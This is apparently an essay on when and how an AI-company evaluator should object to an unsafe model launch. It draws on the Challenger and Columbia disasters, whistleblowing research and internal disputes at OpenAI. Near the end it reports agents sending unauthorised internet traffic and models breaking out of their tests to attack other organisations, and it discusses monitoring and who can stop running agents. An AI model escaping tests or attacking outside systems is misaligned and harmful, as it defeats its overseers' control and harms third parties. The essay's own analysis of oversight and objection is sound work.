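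This dispute has little effect on whether the evaluator should object. Averaging 4% and 1% gives 2.5%, which is below the invented threshold for disclosure but five times the threshold for objecting. Even if all five of the other evaluators were certain that the launch was safe, the average of the six opinions would be about 0.67%, which still justifies an objection. Disagreement with well-informed colleagues is a good reason not to go to a newspaper, but a poor reason not to raise the concern in an email.

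The evaluator can't avoid the choice by suspending judgement either. A doctor may suspend judgement about whether surgery or medication is better, but while she hesitates the patient isn't having surgery. Likewise, if nobody at the company can decide whether the model is safe, the launch goes ahead on Friday as scheduled. The divided insiders who spoke to Mills faced a larger version of this problem, because the training of new models continues while they argue unless someone stops it.

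### Money, status and heroism

Colleagues may also disagree because some of them would lose money if the danger were real. According to *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, nearly all staff at AI companies receive much of their pay in equity, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release. If they raise the alarm and the company stops releasing models, their shares will probably lose value. Paying evaluators in cash would remove that conflict. But a commenter on the essay suggested that colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who holds equity and loses money by giving it.

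Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, accepted that equity could bias him but decided to take it for the time being, partly so that he could give money away. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. An Anthropic employee commented on the post that they doubted equity influenced their own decisions much, and thought their friends, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know biased them more. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, and if so, paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would leave the larger bias in place.

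Employees can also want the danger to be real, because they would be seen as heroes for stopping a disaster but as nuisances for worrying about a filter that worked. Jacob Coxon's resignation is an example of how incentives can conflict. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and his resignation post received more than 115 million views. The lost shares are evidence that he wasn't exaggerating the danger for money, but neither they nor the views can show whether the prospect of attention influenced him.

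Since neither bias is easy to detect in oneself, the evaluator could write down, before the next round of tests, which results would change their mind. They could also ask themselves whether they would still disclose if nobody would ever learn who did it. Neither check is conclusive, but the size of the possible error matters more for some actions than for others. If the evaluator believes the danger is 4% when it is really 1%, objecting is still right, but disclosing is a mistake.

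### Who has to prove what

The executive may tell the evaluator to prove that the model is dangerous. Managers made a similar demand of engineers before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the company is the one that wants to expose other people to a risk. It should have to show that the risk is acceptable, and someone who objects needs only a doubt worth checking. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Inductive Risk*, thinks scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly." The burden moves to the evaluator once they consider disclosure, because they too would then be exposing other people to a risk.

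William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after losing trust in how its leaders made such decisions, tried to describe what a company should have to show. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, ranks the evidence that an AI system is safe, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risk is impossible.
2. A solid theory of the technology that allows precise estimates of the risk.
3. A safety case (an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen) that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing.
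4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that do bring them out, after which the developers understand the cause and fix it deeply enough to prevent similar problems.
6. Tests that bring them out, after which the developers patch only the behaviour they found.
7. An argument for safety that has significant holes when independent people examine it.
8. An argument that no independent person has examined.
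9. "Vibes", meaning that people have used the system a little and think it is probably fine.

Saunders thinks the first kind is impossible for AI and the second probably impossible too. He considers the sixth unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a problem can't know how many similar ones remain. The filter in the hospital case is roughly the sixth kind, since it blocks some requests without changing what the model can do. If nobody outside the safeguards team has examined the argument for relying on it, the evidence may be closer to the eighth. The evaluator can point this out without estimating p, by asking the executive what kind of evidence the company has.

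Saunders also wants the benefits of a risky decision to exceed its harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, and wants people without a financial stake to review the case. Requiring that margin could rule out many launches that would do more good than harm, including some that would help doctors. The requirement is easier to defend when a launch could cause an irreversible disaster.

Saunders considers the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it wouldn't. Saunders can imagine accepting the test on such strong evidence, but would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. He isn't sure what chance of catastrophe would have been too high, but thinks 1 in 1,000 probably would have been. In 1953, Rudner wondered what probability of safety the bomb's designers had required,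 and whether they had consciously asked the question.

Scott Aaronson's limit of 2% is twenty times higher, though he was judging the whole development of AI and not a single decision. Both limits are hard to apply because the evidence AI companies can collect rarely supports such small numbers. After 50 runs without a bad answer, the failure rate could still be nearly 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs, and even those would cover only the kinds of request that somebody had thought to test. The evaluator may therefore be right that the company hasn't shown the model to be safe, even without being able to show that it is dangerous. That is a good reason to ask for a delay and more tests, but it isn't enough to justify sending the results to a newspaper.

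## What does objecting inside the company require?

An employee can ask for a delay well or badly. In the best-documented attempt, on the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger in freezing weather. Their managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from both sides, and several of the engineers continued to describe the argument for decades.

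### The seals

Each booster was a stack of segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Hot gas that got past both rings could burn through the side of the rocket. In January 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters from an unusually cold launch and found that gas had got past the first ring in two joints. According to Boisjoly's *Pre-Disaster Background*, his colleague Arnie Thompson then squeezed an O-ring between two plates, moved the plates slightly apart, and timed how long the rubber took to spring back and touch both again. At 100°F (38°C) it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In a real launch, gas could leak past the rings within 0.6 seconds of ignition. Thiokol's managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA didn't see them until July.

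On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the worst failure so far happened again in a more vulnerable joint, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life." He asked for an official full-time team to fix the problem. He got one, but it was short of staff and equipment. In October he complained in another report that six to eight people had to handle every purchase request. He gave that report to his boss's secretary and never heard back.

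### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall to 18°F overnight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon, and one of them, Robert Ebeling, called Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the site. McDonald wanted the launch decision to be an engineering decision, so he told Ebeling to bring in Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to come back with a recommended launch temperature.

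Thiokol described its worries to NASA in a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager, thought the company was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call but thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he decided not to take the matter higher.

The main call began at 8:45. The engineers had put together fourteen charts in less than an hour. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA shouldn't launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They expected 29°F in the morning. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for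 NASA, didn't think the data justified a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, said he couldn't recommend launching, then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The discussion was supposed to take five minutes but lasted half an hour. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls that the general manager, Jerry Mason, began by saying softly that they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, but stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease from the cold flight, then gave up too. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four senior managers decided among themselves to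 recommend the launch. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Kilminster went back on the line and read out the managers' reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

McDonald, in Florida, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. He said he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and the rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He added that he wouldn't want to have to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him it wasn't his concern but that they would pass on his points. Around midnight they telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice, but apparently not the O-rings. Aldrich,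 the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections.

McDonald also refused to sign the recommendation. "I just thought we were taking risks we shouldn't be taking," he said in an interview quoted in KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021). Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway. Either way, the refusal didn't hold up the launch for long, because Kilminster signed in Utah and the company faxed the page to NASA before midnight.

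### Did the engineers do enough?

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, thought the engineers had argued incompetently. In *Visual Explanations* he complained that none of their charts plotted damage against temperature for every earlier flight, including those with no damage. He claimed that a single graph would have shown that the cold was dangerous, and that nobody would then have dared to launch. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* makes the same argument and adds that the graph would have changed the engineers' warning from "out of the field database" to "you will kill everyone aboard."

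Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that the engineers couldn't have drawn the graph because they knew the temperature of the O-rings on only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures in September and received nothing. Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ by ten degrees or more. It also plots a score for general damage to the rings, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring wouldn't seal at all.

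Boisjoly was not a neutral judge of his own charts, but the point about the missing data is specific and answers the charge of incompetence. It doesn't show that the charts were good. Robison and colleagues admit that two flights are weak evidence of a trend, and the engineers' own charts listed four test firings at 47 to 52°F in which no gas got past the rings. None of the charts Boisjoly reproduces mentions the crew. The engineers privately believed that no shuttle should fly until the fault was found and fixed. But NASA had decided in August to keep flying during the redesign, so they fell back on 53°F, which looked arbitrary to people who didn't know why they had chosen it.

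The silence at the end of the call is harder to defend. Brian Russell, another of the engineers, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that not speaking up then was his biggest regret: "I wish I'd have said that there's a dissenting view here" (*40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster*, 2026). Ebeling, who hadn't confronted the managers that night, also came to feel he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

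Telling NASA that Thiokol's engineers still objected might have helped. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. That testimony, given after the disaster, may be self-serving, and Lucas had learned by 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching. McDonald had also argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in person without changing their minds. But Hardy had promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, and he might have asked more questions if he had heard that the engineers still objected.

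Boisjoly felt he had done all he could. He also told the Commission that managers are entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide against it. That seems right, but they aren't entitled to mislead the customer about what the engineers think. Kilminster's fax described the case for launching as an "engineering assessment," which Boisjoly calls a lie. Robison and colleagues conclude that the engineers did what they were obliged to do. They certainly met their obligations to their managers, but they still owed it to the crew to tell NASA that they objected. It is easy to see why nobody did so at eleven at night, in front of an angry customer and a boss who had just made up his mind.

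### An email that nobody received

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wanted photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. On 21 January he emailed colleagues to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance," as UPI (2003) reported. When managers decided not to ask for the pictures, he drafted a stronger message. In the draft, published as SpaceRef's *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (2003), he called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible," explained which damage could be grave, and admitted that even good pictures might not settle the matter. He also mentioned NASA's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something wasn't safe, according to *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003).

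Rocha addressed the draft to more than a dozen officials but never sent it. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rocha had given a printout to a supervisor instead, apparently because he was worried about the tone. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth ten days after Rocha wrote the draft.

Rocha was far from the only person who might have changed the outcome. The investigators' report, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities, and the investigation board, CAIB, blamed organisational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion." Still, Rocha's draft was in some ways a better objection than the Challenger charts, because it was blunt about the danger and asked for little. But he never sent it, and sending even a duller email would have done more good.

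### What a sufficient objection contains

These cases suggest six requirements.

1. **It reaches someone who can change the decision.** Boisjoly's October report got as far as a secretary, and the Challenger engineers relied on Reinartz to tell Aldrich. An objector has to find out who decides, and shouldn't assume that a message will travel upwards by itself.
2. **It states the danger and the evidence plainly.** Lovingood and Reinartz disagreed about whether Thiokol had even recommended a delay. McDonald's one remark before the private discussion concerned the second O-ring's ability to seal, and Hardy took it as support for launching. "I recommend against launching, because people may die" is hard to misunderstand.
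3. **It says what would change the objector's mind.** Boisjoly couldn't say at what temperature the seals would fail. But he knew what was wrong with the test at 30°F that his managers relied on, which used a solid block that couldn't flex like a real joint. He could have asked for the same test on a joint that flexed. That would have given his opponents something to do besides demanding proof.
4. **It offers an alternative to cancellation.** Thiokol proposed waiting for warmer weather, but Mulloy feared that a 53°F limit might mean waiting until April. McDonald could see why NASA resisted that figure. He couldn't see how it could accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood anyone to have approved the rocket. Unfortunately, he made this argument only to the people beside him in Florida, while Utah was off the line. An objector shouldn't offer a compromise they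 think is dangerous, but a smaller request is often easier to grant.
5. **It leaves a record.** Twelve days after the disaster, McDonald heard a NASA official tell the Commission only that Thiokol had had some concerns but approved the launch. He stood up and said that the company had recommended against it in writing. Thiokol demoted him for speaking up, and relented after a congressman threatened its NASA contracts.
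6. **The objector escalates it if nobody answers.** Boisjoly's October report needed a second copy to someone else.

An executive can answer an objection without agreeing with it. If the executive replies to the evaluator with new test results for the filter, that is an answer, even if the evaluator still thinks the launch is a mistake. "Noted" and "everyone else is comfortable" are not answers, and neither is a reply to a different objection. The Challenger managers gave reasons, but mostly about how much erosion an O-ring could survive, when the engineers were worried that it wouldn't seal in the first place.

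With five days to go, the evaluator in the hospital case might write to the executive:

> I recommend we don't launch on Friday. In 3 of 50 runs, the model gave usable help with an attack on a hospital network. We are relying on the filter, but I can't find any test of the model and filter together. If the filter misses 5% of these requests, someone who tries 500 times will probably succeed. I'd withdraw this objection if the filter blocked all of 3,000 new versions of the requests, which the safeguards team could run by Wednesday. If there isn't time, could we at least suspend accounts after three blocked requests? Please let me know by Wednesday noon what you've decided and why.

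Both requests would make a large difference. If the filter blocks all 3,000 requests, the chance of success in 500 attempts probably falls from nearly 80% to 3% or less. Suspending accounts is cruder but quicker. An attacker who loses the account at the third blocked request has less than a 1% chance of getting usable help before then, and would need about 160 accounts to restore the original odds. The evaluator may not know whether the company can detect someone who opens 160 accounts, but the executive can find out.

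If Wednesday passes without an answer, the evaluator still has two days to go to the executive's superior, the compliance team or the board. If the executive responds to the evidence and goes ahead, the evaluator has probably done what objecting requires, apart from making sure that anyone higher up who must approve the launch knows an evaluator opposes it. Engineering codes set further duties for engineers whose warnings fail, but those mainly concern telling people outside the company.

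### Who can stop a launch?

However well an employee objects, someone else makes the decision. Some industries give workers stop-work authority, which lets any of them halt work they think is unsafe. Toyota's version is the andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. In the go/no-go poll before a rocket launch, the launch team asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown.

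In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use both examples to ask who inside an AI company has this kind of power. They want companies to say publicly who can stop a model's training or deployment, or an agent that is already running, and who is accountable for letting it continue. Someone who can only recommend a delay doesn't count. Companies should give a name, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and either evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop or an admission that nobody has. The authors also want companies to record each challenge before the decision and answer it in writing, but keep the challenger's name out of the public summary.

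Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, since Hardy had said he wouldn't launch without its agreement. But the veto belonged to the company, and its managers gave it up in half an hour. Reinartz's final question was a sort of poll in which silence counted as "go." Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him. If each engineer had been required to say "go" or "no-go" aloud, Boisjoly would have had to lie to let the launch proceed. McDonald's refusal to sign was weaker than a "no-go" because somebody else could sign instead.

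AI companies would find polls harder to organise because, while a rocket launch has a countdown, staff may start using a new model internally weeks before anyone calls it a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand the wider significance until an audit in July. A poll before a public release would have come too late to help. Someone would have needed the authority to stop the agents in May, and a reason to think the puzzling traffic justified stopping them.

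There is also a good case against giving every employee a veto. The more people who hold a veto, the more likely it is that someone will use it mistakenly, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 2,000 employees had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe launch, at least one would stop it about 86% of the time. Some of the blocked launches would help patients, and some might fix dangerous faults in older models. Employees can also use their vetoes to bargain for things unrelated to safety. A company that dislikes vetoes can hire people who won't use them, or define the permitted grounds so narrowly that they never apply.

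Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn against using the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either careful supervision or careless work earlier on. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative. They also compare a badly designed system of blame to one where surgeons keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

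A temporary hold avoids most of these problems. Suppose any of the six evaluators can delay a launch for two days, after which a named executive can restart it by answering the objection in writing. If they wrongly use this power on a quarter of safe launches, the average delay is about half a day per safe launch. The Challenger engineers needed little more than that to make sure Aldrich heard them. An executive determined to launch could still do so, but a hold would stop one who hasn't had time to think or who hopes nobody will ask for reasons.

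### Lies, sabotage and threats

The duty to oppose a launch is a duty to use legitimate means, which are open ways of opposing a decision that leave it with the people entitled to make it. Refusing to sign is legitimate because everyone can see the refusal and decide what to do about it. Saying "I'll resign if you launch" is also legitimate if the employee means it, since the employee is free to leave. The duty doesn't permit an evaluator without a veto to create one by reporting 13 bad runs instead of 3, breaking the serving system on Thursday night, or threatening to publish the executive's private messages. McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry was a warning about what might happen. It would have been a threat if he had said he would ruin Mulloy unless Mulloy gave in.

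Deception and secret sabotage also make mistakes harder to correct. If the evaluator misreads 3 bad runs but reports them honestly, a colleague can notice the mistake. But a colleague who checks 10 invented runs will find a fraud, and executives will have a reason to doubt every later warning. If they normally act on one true warning in five, and discovering one fake halves that rate, they will act on two of the next twenty true warnings instead of four, so a lie that prevented one disaster could easily allow two others.

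Challenger is a difficult test of this limit. NASA asked Boisjoly for numbers, and he admitted he had none. Suppose he had made some up, saying a flexing joint had leaked at 30°F. His managers would have found it much harder to reverse their recommendation, and seven people would probably have lived. If Ross's lie to the murderer is permissible, this one may seem so too, since it is hard to believe that NASA's right to accurate data mattered more than the crew's lives.

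But that judgement relies on what everyone learned the next morning. In a later memoir quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Boisjoly recalled believing that the chance of success was practically zero. He was less certain in his notebook that night, where he wrote that he hoped the launch wouldn't end in catastrophe. The next morning he told colleagues he hoped the seals would come back burned almost through, so that someone with authority would finally stop the flights. He wouldn't have hoped for that if he had been sure the rocket would explode. Boisjoly had good reasons to be afraid, but so do many people whose fears turn out to be wrong, and a rule that let him fake a test would let them do it too.

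An employee would need much more than fear to justify breaking the limit. In the strongest case, the executive has read the evaluator's results, agrees that the model will let attackers shut down hospitals tonight, and orders the launch anyway. Nobody on the board answers the phone. The engineer who runs the serving system has refused to start it, and a colleague is about to do so. The engineer could then justifiably switch the system off, provided that this harms nobody and that others can switch it back on. Even then, the engineer should do it openly, tell everyone at once, and stay to answer for it. Secretly corrupting the model would be harder to justify, because the board couldn't reverse that decision without first discovering it.

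## Do objections from inside change decisions?

An employee who sticks to legitimate means depends on other people to listen, and it is hard to find out how often they do. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied whether people speak up about wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards, but an unsafe launch may involve no wrongdoing. Disputes inside AI companies are more relevant, but there are only a handful, and the public usually hears about one because somebody was unhappy with how it ended.

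### Who speaks up

Objections can't change a decision if nobody raises them. To show how many people keep quiet, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, cite an experiment run in Amsterdam by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012). A stern experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a sensory deprivation study whose first participants had panicked. Some had hallucinated, and two had asked him to stop, but he had carried on. He wanted each student to write a message persuading friends to take part in a repeat, using words like "superb" and leaving out the bad effects. He then left the student alone for seven minutes with a computer, a mailbox, and forms for reporting the research to an ethics committee.

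Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message, 21 (14%) refused and 14 (9%) reported the experimenter. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students, only about 4% said they would obey, and about 65% said they would report him. So an evaluator's confidence that they would object to an unsafe launch is very weak evidence that they will.

Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had also written the message. Most of those who refused to write it seem to have lost interest in what was going on around them, including the forms. They protected their own friends, but the committee learned nothing from them. An engineer who quietly declines to run a release does much the same. We can't tell from the experiment whether reporting works, because the committee had no real decision to change. The students also had no jobs to lose and no professional duty to look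 for danger, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

Employees seem more likely to report wrongdoing than the students were. Dungan and colleagues analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Just under half of these witnesses (1,764) reported it to someone who could act, such as a supervisor, an inspector or a member of Congress. Another 1,312 told nobody, and about 600 told only friends, family, co-workers or someone they didn't identify. People may overstate their own good conduct in surveys, and 42% of those invited didn't answer this one. But the employees also had months to decide, while the students had minutes, and most of the employees weren't facing the person they would be reporting. The survey is probably the better guide to what an evaluator will do with five days to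 write an email, while the experiment is probably the better guide to what an engineer will do when their boss is waiting for a signature.

Employees who cared about the fair treatment of people outside their organisation were more likely to report, and those who worried about being disloyal were less likely. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five earlier online studies that tested whether that balance could be shifted. In the last study, 157 people who did small online tasks for pay wrote an essay about why workers should be either fair to one another or loyal. Each then saw some shoddy work, supposedly by the previous participant, and rated on a seven-point scale whether that person had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies. Those who had written about fairness averaged 4.36, compared with 3.72 for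 those who had written about loyalty.

That is a fairly large effect for a short essay, but these people risked nothing by reporting a stranger they couldn't see. In another of the studies, which asked 142 people about imagined crimes, the essays made almost no difference to whether people would report a stranger (5.48 against 5.37) but a much larger difference for a family member (4.44 against 3.56). If the same is true at work, an executive who opens the launch meeting by talking about sticking together will most influence the evaluators who like their colleagues best.

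An objector may also get less credit than a whistleblower. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches?* (2024), Berry, Silver and Shaw found that people thought better of a worker who reported a colleague for stealing computer code than of one who kept quiet. They gave no such credit for reporting a colleague who was just bad at coding. Disputes about launches are mostly about judgement, so an evaluator who says the safeguards team has overrated its filter is closer to someone reporting a bad coder. Unlike a bad coder, though, a weak filter could endanger hospital patients, so colleagues might give the evaluator more credit.

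### What keeps people quiet

Some employees say nothing because they expect nothing to change. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part time for a business degree. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. One, at a non-profit organisation, said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

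They gave several reasons, and most people gave more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Too junior, new or inexperienced | 32.5% |
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| Losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Hurting or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
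| An unapproachable boss | 20% |

Interviews with forty volunteers from one university can't show how common each reason is, and the 85% counts anyone who had ever kept quiet, even once. But they do show how employees come to think objecting is futile. Many hadn't tried it themselves, but had watched what happened to someone else or talked to equally discouraged colleagues. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed co-workers knew of the same problem and felt just as unable to mention it. An objection might have been useless in some of those offices, but in others everyone may have been waiting for somebody else to find out whether it was. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, including a laboratory experiment, that found feeling powerless plays a key part in silence.

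At AI companies, a sense of mission may make this worse. On Hidden Brain's *When Doing Right Feels Wrong*, the host asked Waytz whether people are slower to report an organisation that they believe does great good. Waytz called this a testable hypothesis, though nobody in the conversation knew of any evidence for it. He could see how people might reason that reporting the organisation would weaken it and therefore its good work. An evaluator who believes their company is more careful than its rivals might easily think this way.

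The fear of punishment is better founded, whatever protection the law offers. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 fraud lawsuits against large US companies and found that employees had exposed only about 18% of the frauds. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or substantially changed their duties. The figure was much lower in a 2011 survey of US workers summarised by the CFA Institute, where 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation.

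The two numbers differ mainly because they cover different groups of people. Dyck and his co-authors counted employees whose names became attached to a major public fraud, whereas the survey included anyone who had reported anything to a manager. An evaluator who writes to the executive is much more like the people in the survey. But 46% of the workers who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet said they feared retaliation, and some of them may have been right. If the people in most danger are the most likely to stay silent, 22% underestimates the risk they would have faced.

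### Whether companies act on what they hear

The largest body of evidence comes from hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller lawsuits and fines. Stubben and Welch had thought the opposite result was also possible, since more reports might mean that a company has more problems. The result fits their other explanation, that reports might alert managers to problems early enough to fix them.

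According to an article from NAVEX Global (2018), which sells the reporting system and supplied the data, an increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements. That increase is roughly the gap between a typical company and one in the top sixth. The benefit is modest, and the reports may not have caused all of it. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and a well-run company may both welcome complaints and face fewer lawsuits.

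These reports also differ greatly from objections to a launch. About 55% concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. Someone who reports harassment is usually asking the company to enforce an existing rule, whereas the evaluator is asking it to give up a release date. The researchers also couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't identify objections to a product. Their results make it hard to believe that managers ignore everything employees report, but they don't show how managers respond when acting on a report would require a major sacrifice. The NAVEX article adds that many executive teams told compliance officers that their goal was to have no reports at all, which a company can easily achieve by not telling staff that the reporting system exists.

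### Disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI staff won an argument while the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by how dangerous they are. The highest level, Critical, included models that could find and exploit weaknesses in all software, or do AI research with no human help. According to Saunders, the first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be Critical, and a senior executive suggested to him that the company might want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the two highest levels, High and Critical, unless it could first reduce the risk, and the company made that promise.

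The objections did not change who would decide. An advisory group would advise on whether a model was safe enough, but the chief executive could overrule it, and Saunders saw no clear role for anyone outside the company. This is one participant's account, and the executive might remember the discussion differently. The promise itself did become OpenAI's public position, and Saunders credits the company for it. The timing probably helped, because the staff were asking for a few words in a draft when there was no launch date to defend and no customers were waiting.

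The promise also depended on rating the models correctly. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that OpenAI gave its safety teams nine days to test GPT-4o, a model it wanted to show the day before a Google event in May 2024. The teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told them the date couldn't move. One source said that after the launch, a safety researcher found that the model might belong at the High level for its power to persuade people. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw, that the original rating of Medium was right, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. If the researcher was right, the company broke its promise without meaning to, because it hadn't finished checking.

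That September, OpenAI released o1, a model designed to reason through harder problems. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that many of the teams under Murati thought it wasn't ready. Some staff considered it unsafe, and some thought its performance was too inconsistent. The chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to release it quickly, partly to impress investors, and the company went ahead despite the objections. The team that normally finishes refining a model before its release was still working on o1 weeks afterwards.

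OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterisations and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release had shown rigorous testing and that the company had delivered o1 safely. Both sides could be partly right, because a product can be unfinished without being dangerous, and the anonymous sources seem to have had both complaints in mind. At first the public got only a less capable preview and a smaller version, which may have been a concession to the objectors. The absence of obvious harm from o1 doesn't prove the objectors were mistaken, since a launch with a 5% chance of disaster goes well 19 times out of 20.

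According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives because they were concerned that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models broke out of their tests and attacked other organisations. OpenAI now says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

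In their reply, the executives explained why monitoring would be inconvenient but did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. The employees had also identified roughly the right weakness, since OpenAI took about two months to understand the odd traffic from its agents. Better monitoring might have shortened that delay, or it might have produced one more puzzling alert that nobody followed up. Whether or not acting on it would have prevented the attacks, the employees' warning was specific, timely and easy to investigate. It met most of the requirements for a good objection but made no visible difference.

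David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, generalised from failures like these in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI companies need standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. News Radio 570 WWNC's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported the essay alongside OpenAI's recent delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was delayed because it didn't meet the company's safety standards. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, responded to Robinson that OpenAI doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. The company had also paused training on its most advanced models until it could add safeguards.

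The delay is consistent with Robinson's view, because a company with poor habits can still stop a model that fails its tests badly enough. But it is evidence against the gloomier view that OpenAI will release anything. Jain credited the test results and mentioned no objection from staff. That distinction may be artificial, since people ran the tests and someone presumably told Jain what the results meant. If an evaluator advised against releasing Astra and Jain agreed, both would have considered that ordinary work rather than an objection.

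### The objections nobody hears about

The main difficulty in judging how often objections succeed is that successful ones usually go unreported. When an objection works, the executive moves the date, the team fixes the fault, and no one has any reason to call a journalist. Kahn and colleagues mention in passing that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier models when the safety teams asked for more time, even though the commercial teams opposed the delays. These successful objections became public only because a later one failed.

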